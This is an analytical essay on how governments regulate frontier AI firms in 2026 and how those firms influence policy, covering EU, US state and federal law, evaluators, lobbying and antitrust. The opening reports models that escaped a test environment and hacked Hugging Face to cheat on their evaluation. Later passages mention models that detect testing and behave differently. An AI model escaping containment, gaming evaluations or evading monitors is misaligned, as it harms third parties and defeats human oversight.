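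Two incidents in July 2026 gave regulators real cases to consider. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models reached the internet through an unknown flaw in another company's software and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on their own evaluation. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that its models had hacked three organisations during testing.

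### The laws in force

The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Since August 2025, every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has had to document it, summarise its training data and follow a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also test it for serious dangers, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A code of practice explains how to comply, and a company that does not sign it must show by other means that it complies.

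California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical incidents. It also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to resemble SB 53, creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
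|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the systemic-risk duties | 10<sup>26</sup> operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Close to California's |
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Power to test a model | Yes | No | No |
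| Power to order a recall | Yes | No express power | No express power |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The United States has no binding federal statute on frontier models. Federal officials rely on the voluntary testing framework, the companies' promises in the White House Accord and older laws such as the export control statute.

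### Obtaining information

Developers usually use their best models internally before anyone else can. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, call this "internal deployment" and expect that some models will never be released. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover these. The report examines more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the United States and the EU. In most of them, the word "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release, but a company could dispute that reading in court. SB 53 is clearer, because it requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

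The companies still supply those summaries. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter to EU leaders from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

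An incident can also go unreported because the law defines reportable incidents narrowly. Under SB 53, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI could argue that it had nothing to report to California.

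European officials did no better at first. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai).

Since 2 August, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to use *Article 91* of the AI Act to compel developers to provide documents and information by a deadline. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which matters because an employee may be the only person willing to contradict the company's account.

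The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's attacks because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. In November, four months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission, the regulator with the strongest legal powers, was still asking, Uuk reports, how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

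### Testing what the firm says

A regulator that cannot run its own tests has to take the developer's results on trust. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code.

Access to a model is not enough to establish what it can do. A test shows only what the testers managed to get the model to do, and someone with more time or a better technique may get it to do more. Safeguards can hide a dangerous skill, and some models detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

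The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tried to deal with the problem of safeguards by getting models that have few or none. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in spring 2026 to supply such versions, as *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to similar terms in 2024. The centre also oversees a task force of specialists from several agencies, including the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, so it can draw on classified knowledge about cyberattacks and biological weapons that few private testers have.

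The centre's comparison of China's DeepSeek V4 Pro with other models used nine public benchmarks and one internal test, in which models rewrote command-line tools in another programming language. Developers can train a model to do well on a public benchmark, so private tests are better evidence, but they are expensive because staff have to keep writing new ones as models improve.

### Staff, money and computers

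Counts of the EU's enforcement staff vary. Stan put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people just before the new powers took effect. A few days later, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies. These two July figures probably describe much the same team, because in late September the New York Times counted only about 40 people in the office's AI safety unit, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). Eight think tanks have asked the Commission to increase the number to 160 by 2030, according to the Czech news item *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (AI Founders, 2026).

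The US centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Its director was hired and fired within days in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute now also runs the centre. It has been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Even OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

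Britain's AI Security Institute is the best equipped of the three, with a budget of about £66 million a year and, in 2025, more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to national supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 320 times as many. The gap is less serious than it looks because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, but it matters more when testers want to repeat a developer's experiments or run many copies of a model for days.

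Governments may find it harder to close the gap in pay than the gap in hardware. In 2025 the British institute advertised research jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000, and the main US federal pay scale has a maximum just under $200,000. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Governments can still recruit people who distrust the companies or want to do public service, but they will struggle to keep them for long.

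The British institute cannot legally require developers to provide a model, so it depends on their consent. The AI Office has that power but only about 40 people to exercise it. The American centre lacks both that power and adequate funding.

### Deciding whether a firm broke the rules

The legal question in the European case is whether the Act covers an accident during testing. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers questioned in October whether the Commission could pursue the two companies.

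The Commission's best argument is that the exemption covers the experiment but does not remove the developer's duty to assess the risks of a model it sells. If a model hacks another company during a test, its developer has learned something about the product and should act on it. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The companies can answer that an exemption for testing means little if a regulator can punish them for what happens in a test.

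The Commission's argument is stronger for a model already on sale. One of the two OpenAI models was Sol, part of the GPT-5.6 release that went public on 9 July. If the attack happened after that date, OpenAI could hardly claim that Sol had not yet reached the market. Both companies' incidents also took place before 2 August, while the duties applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them, which gives the companies another ground to contest a fine.

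Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, had already complained that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted.

Tran uses the term "authoritative corrigibility" for whether a finding can reach a body with the power to demand a response and put the problem right. In the United States, the centre that tests models can find a danger but cannot order a company to act on it. It has to send its findings to officials elsewhere in the government, and the public can no longer see them when it passes them on.

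In June 2026 the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of leading models. Hsiao (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*, relayed this account from another outlet, which had interviewed several people familiar with the matter. The Associated Press confirmed in November that publication had stopped and that Congress had been asking why since August, but did not report who gave the order. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

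There are arguments for both changes. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help attackers, and a centre close to the president might get more attention and money. But when the export-control order against Fable 5 came, two days after Hsiao's article, the obvious body to compare it neutrally with other models had stopped publishing. Staff who answer to the White House may also find it harder to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous, or that a disfavoured company's model is safe.

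Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued the government for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with it in September. The administration still refused to produce key documents on its AI testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Penalties

A fine of 3% of turnover would be a serious penalty for Anthropic, nearly $1 billion for 2026 if its revenue in the second half of the year only matched the first half's. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million, about what the company took in every 16 minutes in the first half. The law relies more on embarrassment than on fines, because the state's attorney general, investors and journalists can point to a specific breach when a developer violates its own published safety framework.

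Beyond imposing fines, the European Commission can use Article 93 to ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that ignores the request. A recall would stop the danger in Europe faster than a fine, but it would also take the model away from every European hospital, bank and ministry that uses it. Officials may therefore hesitate to recall the models that people depend on most. The risk of angering the US also deters them, as the EU's recent fines on US technology companies have already irritated the Trump administration.

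By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, a recall or a formal evaluation under the new powers, so its ability to enforce the Act remains untested. The lack of penalties does not show that the Act has failed, because four months is a short time to build a case that will survive in the EU's courts.

### Borrowed inspectors

Some developers now let private evaluators work inside the company. This gives the public access to expertise that governments lack, but the companies decide how much the evaluators see.

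On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it would give six staff from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, access much like its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

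METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

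Faster AI research leaves officials less time to write rules and test models. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Five days after METR's assessment, the company stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have prompted the statement, though Anthropic did not concede METR's point about its existing models.

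The same assessment also exposed the weakness of the arrangement. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too, so readers have to trust METR's summary of material they cannot check. Anthropic's reason is serious, and a cautious government might share it, but a redaction that large is hard to call narrow.

### The comparison with bank examiners

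Anthropic compared METR's staff to resident bank examiners, the government supervisors who work full-time inside the largest American banks. The resemblance is in daily access. An examiner who sits in the building can read internal messages, attend meetings and notice what a bank leaves out of its formal reports. The legal positions are very different:

| | Resident bank examiner | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
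|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Federal law | Anthropic's consent | OpenAI's consent, within an agreed scope |
| What the firm can hold back | Very little | Narrow redactions from published reports | Confidential information in published reports |
| Who reads the findings | The regulator and the bank, in confidence | The public | The public |
| Who can order changes | The examiner's agency | Nobody | Nobody |

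The public learns more from METR than from a bank examiner, whose reports are secret by law, but the examiner's agency can read everything and act on it. If Anthropic's evidence was too sensitive to publish, a government examiner with a security clearance could have sent all of it to a regulator.

Supporters of private evaluators can point out that in 2026 the United States has no well-staffed government inspectorate that could replace METR. METR has expertise that a $10 million centre would struggle to hire, and its criticism of the August report shows that it does not always give a host company a favourable verdict. It also has a long-standing policy of taking no payment from developers for evaluations, unlike auditors and credit-rating agencies, which depend on fees from the companies they judge.

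The main objection is that evaluators value access that the company can end. An organisation whose influence depends on being inside Anthropic has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. The companies also choose whom to admit and what to show them, so the most careful developers are likely to be the most open, and a reckless one can refuse. Because METR works at both Anthropic and OpenAI, anything its methods miss could affect the public's view of two leading developers at once. The outside auditors that six companies have promised to hire under the White House Accord will face similar pressures.

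Legal access to AI firms would not be enough, because regulators must also act on what they find. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, found that supervisors, who had the power to intervene, had identified serious weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

A government could keep the advantages of private evaluators and remove the worst conflict of interest by legally requiring companies to give them access. A company would have to admit an approved evaluator, could not dismiss it for an unwelcome report, and would have to send the full report to a regulator. The public could read a redacted version. The regulator would still need enough skilled staff to understand the full report and act on it, but far fewer than if it did all the testing itself.

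### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI by early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form. Officials could block a model but would have no fixed standard that developers had to meet beforehand.
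- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

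The MONITOR Act would put the greatest strain on state capacity, because every release would have to wait for officials to finish testing the model. A regulator with too few testers would either delay harmless models or approve dangerous ones without testing them properly. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to creating a system like bank examination and would do the most to address the lack of information, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. Even if Congress passed it in early 2027, those measures would not start until the second half of 2028, when companies would have released several more generations of models.

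None of the three bills is likely to pass before the current Congress ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse and sponsors have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' worries about AI and data centres, according to the Financial Times. That improves the bills' chances of a vote, but President Trump could still veto them.

### The effort to override state law

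The administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws, the president issued an executive order in December. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, had the Commerce Department identify laws it considered too burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so California's SB 53 remains in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it.

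A single national rule is reasonable because a developer sells the same model in every state, and fifty sets of reporting duties would cost money without making the model much safer. The federal government also has most of the expertise on cyberattacks and biological weapons. New York partly addressed the concern about differing state rules by bringing its law close to California's. The three proposals in Congress would leave stronger state laws in place, unlike a draft that Anthropic circulated in the autumn.

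The order in which Congress acts matters most. Overriding weaker state duties would sacrifice little oversight if Congress had already created a federal regulator with the power to demand information. But if Congress overrides the states first, large developers will no longer have to report critical incidents to any American authority under a frontier AI law.

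## How AI firms resist and influence governments

AI companies will influence whether Congress overrides the state AI laws they have to obey. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, executives and investors have funded election campaigns, and several developers sell products that government agencies would struggle to replace. Two older theories of business power help explain when such efforts succeed.

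### Investment and public attention

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that business has a privileged position in any market economy. Managers decide how many people to hire and what to build, and voters judge a government largely on the results. Officials can forbid a company to act but usually cannot order it to invest, so they have to make investment attractive. A minister may drop a new tax because she expects factories to close, even if no lobbyist has called her. Lindblom later called the loss of investment an automatic punishment, because it results from each company only protecting its own profits.

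Investors have so much money in AI that they could plausibly punish governments for intervening. Four technology companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026. After officials delayed GPT-5.6 in June, the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called the intervention "hugely bearish" for investors, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, and Trump's adviser David Sacks warned against abandoning a pro-innovation strategy. But investors did not punish the government for long. Anthropic, whose newest models went offline that month, raised a record sum on the stock market in November.

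Many voters also do not want investment in AI data centres. They rejected the centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the day of the November midterm elections, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Lindblom assumed that politicians lose support when investment goes elsewhere, but a local official who turns down a data centre may now gain votes.

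In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), Pepper Culpepper, another political scientist, argued that business has more power over issues the public isn't watching. He compared fights over company takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. When voters paid no attention, managers usually got the rules they wanted, because politicians gained nothing by mastering a technical subject and relied on the companies' expertise. Once an issue became prominent, politicians had to compete for votes on it, and the managers' expertise counted for less.

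AI is now a prominent issue, partly because of the industry's own campaign spending, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported in June. But voters who care about electricity bills and jobs probably do not follow the licensing of model evaluators, and only a handful of companies heard the August briefing on the White House's testing framework. Culpepper's theory therefore still fits the technical details of AI policy, where companies can win with little public attention, but it predicts trouble for them on data centres and jobs.

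Both theories work best when companies want the same thing, but AI developers often don't. When they disagree, politicians can choose their allies and whose expert advice to take.

### Refusal and litigation

Anthropic's refusal to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude is the main case of open resistance. The company could afford to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million because its other business was much larger. A small supplier that depended on military sales could not have held out.

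Going to court brought Anthropic quick but incomplete relief. It won a preliminary order from the California court 17 days after suing, but it is still barred from Pentagon work. Four trade associations supported the company in Washington. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026) argued that if an agency can turn a contract dispute into a security finding, technology companies will reconsider whether selling to the government is worth the risk. An association can make that argument without exposing any one member to retaliation. However, the implied threat to stop selling is not very convincing, because OpenAI, Google and xAI all accepted new Pentagon terms in 2026.

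The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic obeyed and negotiated, and officials withdrew the last controls after 18 days. A company has more reason to negotiate when the officials it might sue can also let it resume sales.

### Lobbying

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying, almost twice as much as before, and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, almost three times as much. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times for these figures, puts Google's spending at about $6.5 million and Microsoft's at about $5 million. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Meta alone spent $5.9 million, according to Gold's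 *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

These sums are small for such companies. Anthropic took in as much revenue in an hour as it spent on lobbying in six months. Lobbying is cheap partly because much of what lobbyists provide is information and draft wording. Congressional offices need both, since members have introduced at least 99 AI-related bills.

Direct access to the president may matter more than spending on lobbying. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told Congress that he and Trump personally negotiated the payment on H200 chip sales to China. Lobbying totals barely reflect such talks.

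Companies also lobby against each other. Anthropic supported the AI safety language in a Massachusetts bill, while OpenAI objected and suggested a requirement closer to one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

### Election spending

The industry's main election tool is the super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if it does not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 midterm cycle, according to a tracker that Stan cites.

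Most of the money came through two networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $20 million to a non-profit in that network on condition that none of it is spent on elections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million himself. The networks' policies are closer than their campaigns suggest. Both support some safeguards, including protection for children online, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Lieu.

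The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, who ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent critic without electing an opponent of regulation. Molly White, who runs the tracker, told Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that such spending is largely meant to send a message to other candidates.

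The networks did worse in the general election. Committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races also lost. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

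The wins and losses do not prove whether the money had an effect. Republicans were losing in many places that night, so some of the losses may have had little to do with the spending. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. A network that mostly supports candidates in safe seats will have many winners, and may gain access to them, even if its spending changes no votes.

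AI industry sources had also given $42 million to Donald Trump by July, out of more than $207 million to federal recipients in this election cycle, according to Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries*. Most of the government's actions towards AI companies in 2026 came from the executive branch, so a donor might reasonably value the president's goodwill above a few seats in Congress. The donation records cannot show whether any company got a favourable decision in return.

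### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that these thresholds mirror California's.

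Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. No other agency could suspend a model. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

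Independent evaluators would examine the companies' models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. They would not need a licence, and a developer could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, collected objections from critics who compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which two House members had introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would not have to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on the market. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim still judged the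 draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and AI that automates AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

The draft was also weaker than what Anthropic had publicly asked for. On 10 June, two days before the export-control letter, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported Amodei's call for mandatory testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that Anthropic also proposed fines tied to a developer's worldwide revenue. The Miami Herald reported that the company asked Congress not to override state rules without a "rigorous" federal law. Chesterman observes that technology companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals. This only partly describes Anthropic, which has supported some state bills.

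A better explanation is what happened in June, when the Commerce Department took Anthropic's models off the market with a private letter. Requiring officials to convince a judge would protect any developer from an official with a grudge. That is a good reason for court review, but it does not justify such a high threshold or a ban on federal standards. Short emergency orders that lapse without a judge's confirmation would restrain officials and still let them act quickly.

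Within days Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Culpepper's theory predicts such a retreat, because the company had more freedom over the text while only congressional offices were reading it.

### Withholding a product

In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the draft AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. A threat to abandon a market of about 450 million people is hard to believe when competitors would take the customers. A threat to withhold one product is more credible because it would cost the company less. In 2024 Meta kept its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

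A supplier has more leverage when an agency has no alternative. In June 2025 Trump suggested cancelling the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire its Dragon capsule, the only American spacecraft then making regular crew flights to the International Space Station. SpaceX also depended on NASA, and Musk took back the statement within hours.

AI models are easier to replace than spacecraft. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, although TechNet warned in its brief that some contractors would have to re-engineer products they had built with it. Anthropic had more leverage with Mythos, which the NSA reportedly deployed despite the Pentagon's ban, but such an advantage lasts only until a competitor builds a comparable model.

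### Executives in uniform

Companies and governments also exchange staff. In June 2025 the US Army commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, Shyam Sankar of the defence contractor Palantir, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief. Their unit, Detachment 201, advises the Army on technology, and each officer was to serve about 120 hours a year.

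The Army gets advice from people it could not afford to hire. In return, the executives learn what the Army is worried about and meet the officers who will shape its future purchases. Bosworth and Weil worked for companies that wanted military business, and OpenAI won its Pentagon agreement that same month. The timing proves little, since officials would have prepared an award of that size well before the ceremony. Keeping the executives out of decisions about their own companies addresses direct favours, but it does less to prevent them from steering the Army towards problems their industry knows how to solve.

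### Why firms cannot simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890, an antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer acting alone may delay a model for any reason, as OpenAI did in late September. But if it delays because a competitor has promised to do the same, customers can argue that the two have agreed to restrict supply, and they can recover three times their losses if they win.

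On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate in slowing AI development. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each replied in agreement that day. Six days later, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all the companies' paying customers. They claimed that a coordinated slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

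The plaintiffs must prove that there was an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. Publicly welcoming a rival's proposal is much weaker evidence than privately promising to delay a particular model.

An agreement among AI companies to slow development for safety reasons might violate antitrust law, even if their intentions were good. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favor of competition. The argument that AI companies should slow down because racing is unsafe looks similar. Developers have more room to agree on technical safety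 standards, which courts usually judge by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

Courts protect companies' right to petition the government together for a law. The plaintiffs in an antitrust suit against four AI companies do not object to such joint petitions, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

Amodei's essay suggested that the government issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that companies need not wait for one. A promise by the Justice Department not to prosecute would not stop private lawsuits, so full protection has to come from statute. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. But using it would let officials decide which talks could go ahead, and developers would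 have another reason to stay on good terms with them.

### Employees

Employees can refuse work that their company has accepted. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and around a dozen resigned. Google promised not to build AI for weapons and let the contract expire in 2019. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir. Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

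The protests of 2026 have achieved less so far. In February hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the terms that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI signed its classified agreement anyway, though it added wording on surveillance a few days later, after staff and the public criticized it. In April hundreds of Google employees objected to classified work, but Google also signed a classified agreement.

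More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor. Anthropic later won in California on the ground that the government had retaliated against its speech, a question on which the engineers had no special knowledge. But their brief may have helped show that people at other AI companies shared Anthropic's concern about Claude's reliability in weapons.

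Resignations and public warnings may influence legislators more than petitions influence managers. In September a researcher leaving Anthropic said people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the warning had jolted some lawmakers, although no law had followed by early December.

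Employees have leverage because skilled researchers are scarce and even the Defense Production Act does not let a president order them to stay. But many hold valuable shares, and a manager can often give disputed work to someone who doesn't object. Employees' objections are most likely to succeed when the work needs particular people and several of them are prepared to leave.

### Who should decide?

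When US officials and Anthropic could not agree on how the military may use Claude, Trump accused the company of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The accusation raises a serious point, since voters can remove a president or a member of Congress but not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Boston Global Forum's *AI Companies and the State* (2026) argues that companies should be free to innovate but should not have "private sovereignty" over national defence. If a few firms control an essential technology and share an objection, they could block a policy that voters and Congress support.

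People who admire Anthropic's limits might dislike another company's. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. Right or wrong, one businessman decided whether an army could carry out an operation.

One reply is that a company's refusal does not block a policy if the government can buy elsewhere. Other developers accepted the Pentagon's terms, so Anthropic's refusal delayed officials and left them with lower-quality AI, but did not stop their policy. Another reply is that the executive branch's own lawyers usually decide first what is "lawful", often in secret. A policy can also be lawful just because legislators have never considered it, as Amodei argued about surveillance.

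The argument for letting AI companies refuse government work starts with freedom of contract. An engineer who thinks a bridge will collapse may decline to build it, even for a government. Refusal can also protect the public. If AI lets a leader abuse power without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, the companies that supply it are among the few who can still refuse to take part. Requiring them to supply anything the executive calls lawful would remove that safeguard.

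But this protection is unreliable. An official planning an abuse can go to the least scrupulous developer, and companies may refuse for commercial reasons or out of political dislike. A developer with no real competitor could use its freedom to refuse to dictate policy.

A company that states its limits before signing a contract gives the government time to find another supplier or ask Congress for the power to compel the company, whereas one that cuts off a working system during an operation makes a decision that belongs to the commander. Even the Boston Global Forum, a critic of private sovereignty, accepts that a supplier may negotiate restrictions, since it recommends audits, enforceable remedies and limits on scope in government contracts.

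A supplier's case for refusing the government weakens as alternatives disappear. If only one developer could provide a defence against an attack already under way, the public would have a strong claim to its help. Congress could define such emergencies in advance and let a court review each order. Congress could also legislate directly on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, which would leave fewer decisions about them to a company's terms of service or a secretary of war.

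## China: party authority over private AI firms

No leading Chinese AI company is known to have defied its government as Anthropic did when it refused the Pentagon's terms, sued over the penalties and criticised officials in public. China is a party-state, in which the Communist Party directs the government and extends its authority into firms. Its officials can influence almost every important decision an AI developer makes, though scholars disagree about how much control this gives them.

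### Three views of the Chinese firm

*Beyond Ownership* (Milhaupt and Zheng, 2015) argues that a Chinese company's ownership is a poor guide to how much control the state has over it. The founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private companies, and of eight of the ten largest internet companies, were current or former members of party-state bodies such as legislatures and advisory conferences. Yet the state often failed to direct companies it owned. In March 2010 it ordered 78 of them to leave the property business, and by December 2012 fewer than a quarter had done so. The paper concludes that large companies, whether private or state-owned, prosper by staying close to officials, and that this closeness also lets them influence policy in their own favour.

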